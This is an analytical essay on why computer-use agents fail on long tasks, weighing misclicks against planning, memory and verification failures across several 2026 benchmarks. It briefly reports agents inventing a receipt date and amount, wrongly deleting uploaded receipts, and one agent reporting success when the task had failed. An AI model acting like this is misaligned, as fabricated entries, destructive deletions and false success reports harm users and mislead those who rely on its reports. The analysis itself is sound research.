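According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents mostly failed for reasons other than basic control of the interface. They lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. These conclusions come from reading runs and labelling their failures, and the paper gives no count of misclicks.

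The label closest to clicking accuracy is "visual-spatial precision", which applies to 45 tasks where geometry or layout matters. One example is rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, where a model can click accurately and still get the dimensions wrong. GPT-5.5's partial score on these tasks was 51.2%, slightly above its overall score, while Claude Opus 4.7's was 43.9%, about five points below its overall score. The lowest scores came on tasks where agents had to work out unstated information, track many items or reconcile conflicting sources.

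One case does involve a misclick. On a travel-booking site, an advertisement moves around the page while the agent decides what to do. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Better grounding would not help, and every retry has the same delay. Only six of the 108 tasks have displays that change continuously like this.

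Agents also failed to check their work or to act on what they found. In the expense task, an agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but submitted the claim with some fields wrong and documents missing. In other runs, agents noticed a problem but carried on with the original plan.

Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair. *OSWorld 2.0* treats this as a sign that agents neglect their mistakes, but an agent that recovers well could have an equally low share, because repairs can take few actions. The successful 50-step episodes in the earlier example contain about two repaired errors. If each takes one undo, repairs make up only about 4% of the actions. Judging recovery also requires knowing how many errors the agents made.

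### Why 318 tool calls are not 318 chances to fail

The idea that every tool call has the same small chance of ruining the task doesn't fit both of Claude Opus 4.7's results. The model completed 13.9% of tasks with 318 calls each, which would imply a 0.62% chance per call. When it could make several calls per turn, it averaged 597 calls. At 0.62% per call, it should then have completed about 2.5% of the tasks, but it completed 18.2%.

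The tasks were the same in both settings, so they did not require the extra calls. An agent can split a piece of work into more calls, look at something twice or repeat a failed action. The number of calls is partly a result of errors, because an agent that gets stuck keeps making calls.

Most actions are also not clicks. Across the models in the behaviour analysis, clicks made up 27% of actions, terminal commands 25%, keyboard shortcuts 14% and waiting 14%. At that share, 318 calls would include about 87 clicks. The proportions depend on the tools available. For instance, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives the agent direct command-line access on the same benchmark, so the agent can avoid some clicks.

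Many of the remaining chances to fail are linked. In a purchasing task, a new chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is working. An agent that misses the message may apply the old rule to every later purchase, so a single mistake would produce many wrong entries.

With several calls per turn, agents see fewer screenshots between actions, so they should be slower to notice a misclick. If unnoticed misclicks were a major cause of failure, completion should have fallen, but it rose by about two tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 and five for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign of a large drop in completion.

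### The same work many times over

Repetitive work comes closer to the assumptions of the independent-error model. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in which an agent processes a series of similar items, such as entering receipts in an expense report or marking exam papers. People need roughly 50 to 200 steps for each task.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer-use tool, filled in 68% of individual fields correctly and completed 51% of items without a mistake. People achieved 88% and 81%. If each receipt had four fields and errors were independent, an agent with 68% of fields correct would complete only about 22% of receipts without a mistake. The agent's mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some items. One cause is that agents often stop before processing every item, which leaves all the remaining fields empty.

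Other failures began with a wrong plan. In one run, an agent clicked "Upload Receipt" before it had opened any receipt, then made up a date and an amount to enter. The agent hit the button it was aiming for, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it chose that button because the label resembled the wording of the task.

Errors can also spread from one item to the next. An amount in the wrong field may take the place of a later entry, and a single wrong amount makes the final total wrong. Wu and colleagues tried to contain such errors with a coordinating program that gave each item to a separate agent, which started without the earlier agents' history. The share of items completed fell from 25% to 16%, although dividing the work should have done no harm if errors on different items were independent.

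In one run, the first four agents entered their receipts correctly. The fifth wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were mistakes and deleted them, then looked for the files in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth found a form with its numerical fields already filled in and assumed that it only had to upload a file. It reported success, although the report was wrong. The sixth agent's failure depended on the fifth's, and it could not have learned what had gone wrong from its own history.

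The agents improved when they could consult a recording of a person processing a few items. A GPT-5 agent, for example, completed 41% of the items with the recording, up from 25% without it. The recording mainly showed the procedure, though it may also have helped the agent find some buttons. Many of the agent's original failures therefore probably happened because it didn't know what to do, and more accurate clicking would not have fixed them.

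The results suggest that misclicks could matter more in software where they are harder to undo. GPT-5.4 completed 67% of items on web forms but only 29% in spreadsheets, while people completed 83% and 76%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy it is to recover from mistakes in each kind of software. A mistake on a web form is usually limited and easy to reverse, whereas a stray drag or a paste in the wrong place can damage a whole spreadsheet. However, the spreadsheet tasks also required the agent to compare more sources, so stray actions alone cannot explain the difference.

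### Accumulated errors in the history

Long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. To address this, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthens short tasks, either by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by joining several tasks together. It measures a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's retries don't add to the length.

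The study covers more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model assigned each failure to one or more of seven categories. One of these, *history error accumulation*, covers mistakes that an agent carries forward from earlier steps, making later steps worse. The other six are problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, limited memory and forgotten constraints.

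As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures became the most common kinds. An agent might delete a database backup before it had finished moving the data, or forget a condition in the user's request. But the paper's introduction attributes long-task failure to a small error rate that compounds at every step. The findings only partly fit that explanation, because the mix of failures would not change if longer tasks simply gave the same errors more chances to occur.

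None of the categories is specific to clicking, so they cannot isolate misclicks. A misclick the agent never noticed could count as history error accumulation, but so could a wrong number copied from one page to the next. The labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues checked them on 40 runs and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between the humans and the language model. Lengthening a task can also add difficulty as well as steps. For example, a robot that does two jobs in a row must also check that the second has not disturbed the first.

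### How much of the decline comes from misclicks?

None of these benchmarks counts misclicks by task length, so the share of the decline caused by misclicks can only be estimated. Inaccurate coordinates contribute nothing to the decline for agents that choose numbered elements instead of coordinates, such as GPT-5 in *AppSim-Bench*.

For agents that use coordinates, the earlier estimate from *MatToolBench* gives a rough starting point. If 1.8% of clicks miss and the agent repairs half of the misses, about 0.9% of clicks are misses that go unrepaired. If six in ten steps are clicks, these misses would ruin about 2% of four-step tasks and 7% of 13-step tasks. An agent that completed 46% of short tasks would then complete about 44% of long ones. Doubao-Seed-1.6 fell from 46% to 21%, so misclicks at this rate would explain less than a tenth of its decline.

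At the same rate, more than half of runs with 87 clicks would contain an unrepaired misclick. The available evidence suggests this estimate is too high for current agents. In Hu and colleagues' office workflows, grounding failures and wrong interface elements together caused only about 13% of the failed runs, and not all of those failures were misclicks.

Misclicks therefore probably explain a small part of the decline on tasks of a dozen steps. Their share is uncertain on workflows of several hundred calls, but evidence from *OSWorld 2.0* and the office workflows suggests that most failures have other causes. These estimates leave out misclicks that the agent repaired but that used up actions it needed later.

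A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks at several lengths, once with coordinates and once with numbered elements. If misclicks accumulate, the gap between the two success rates should widen as the tasks get longer.
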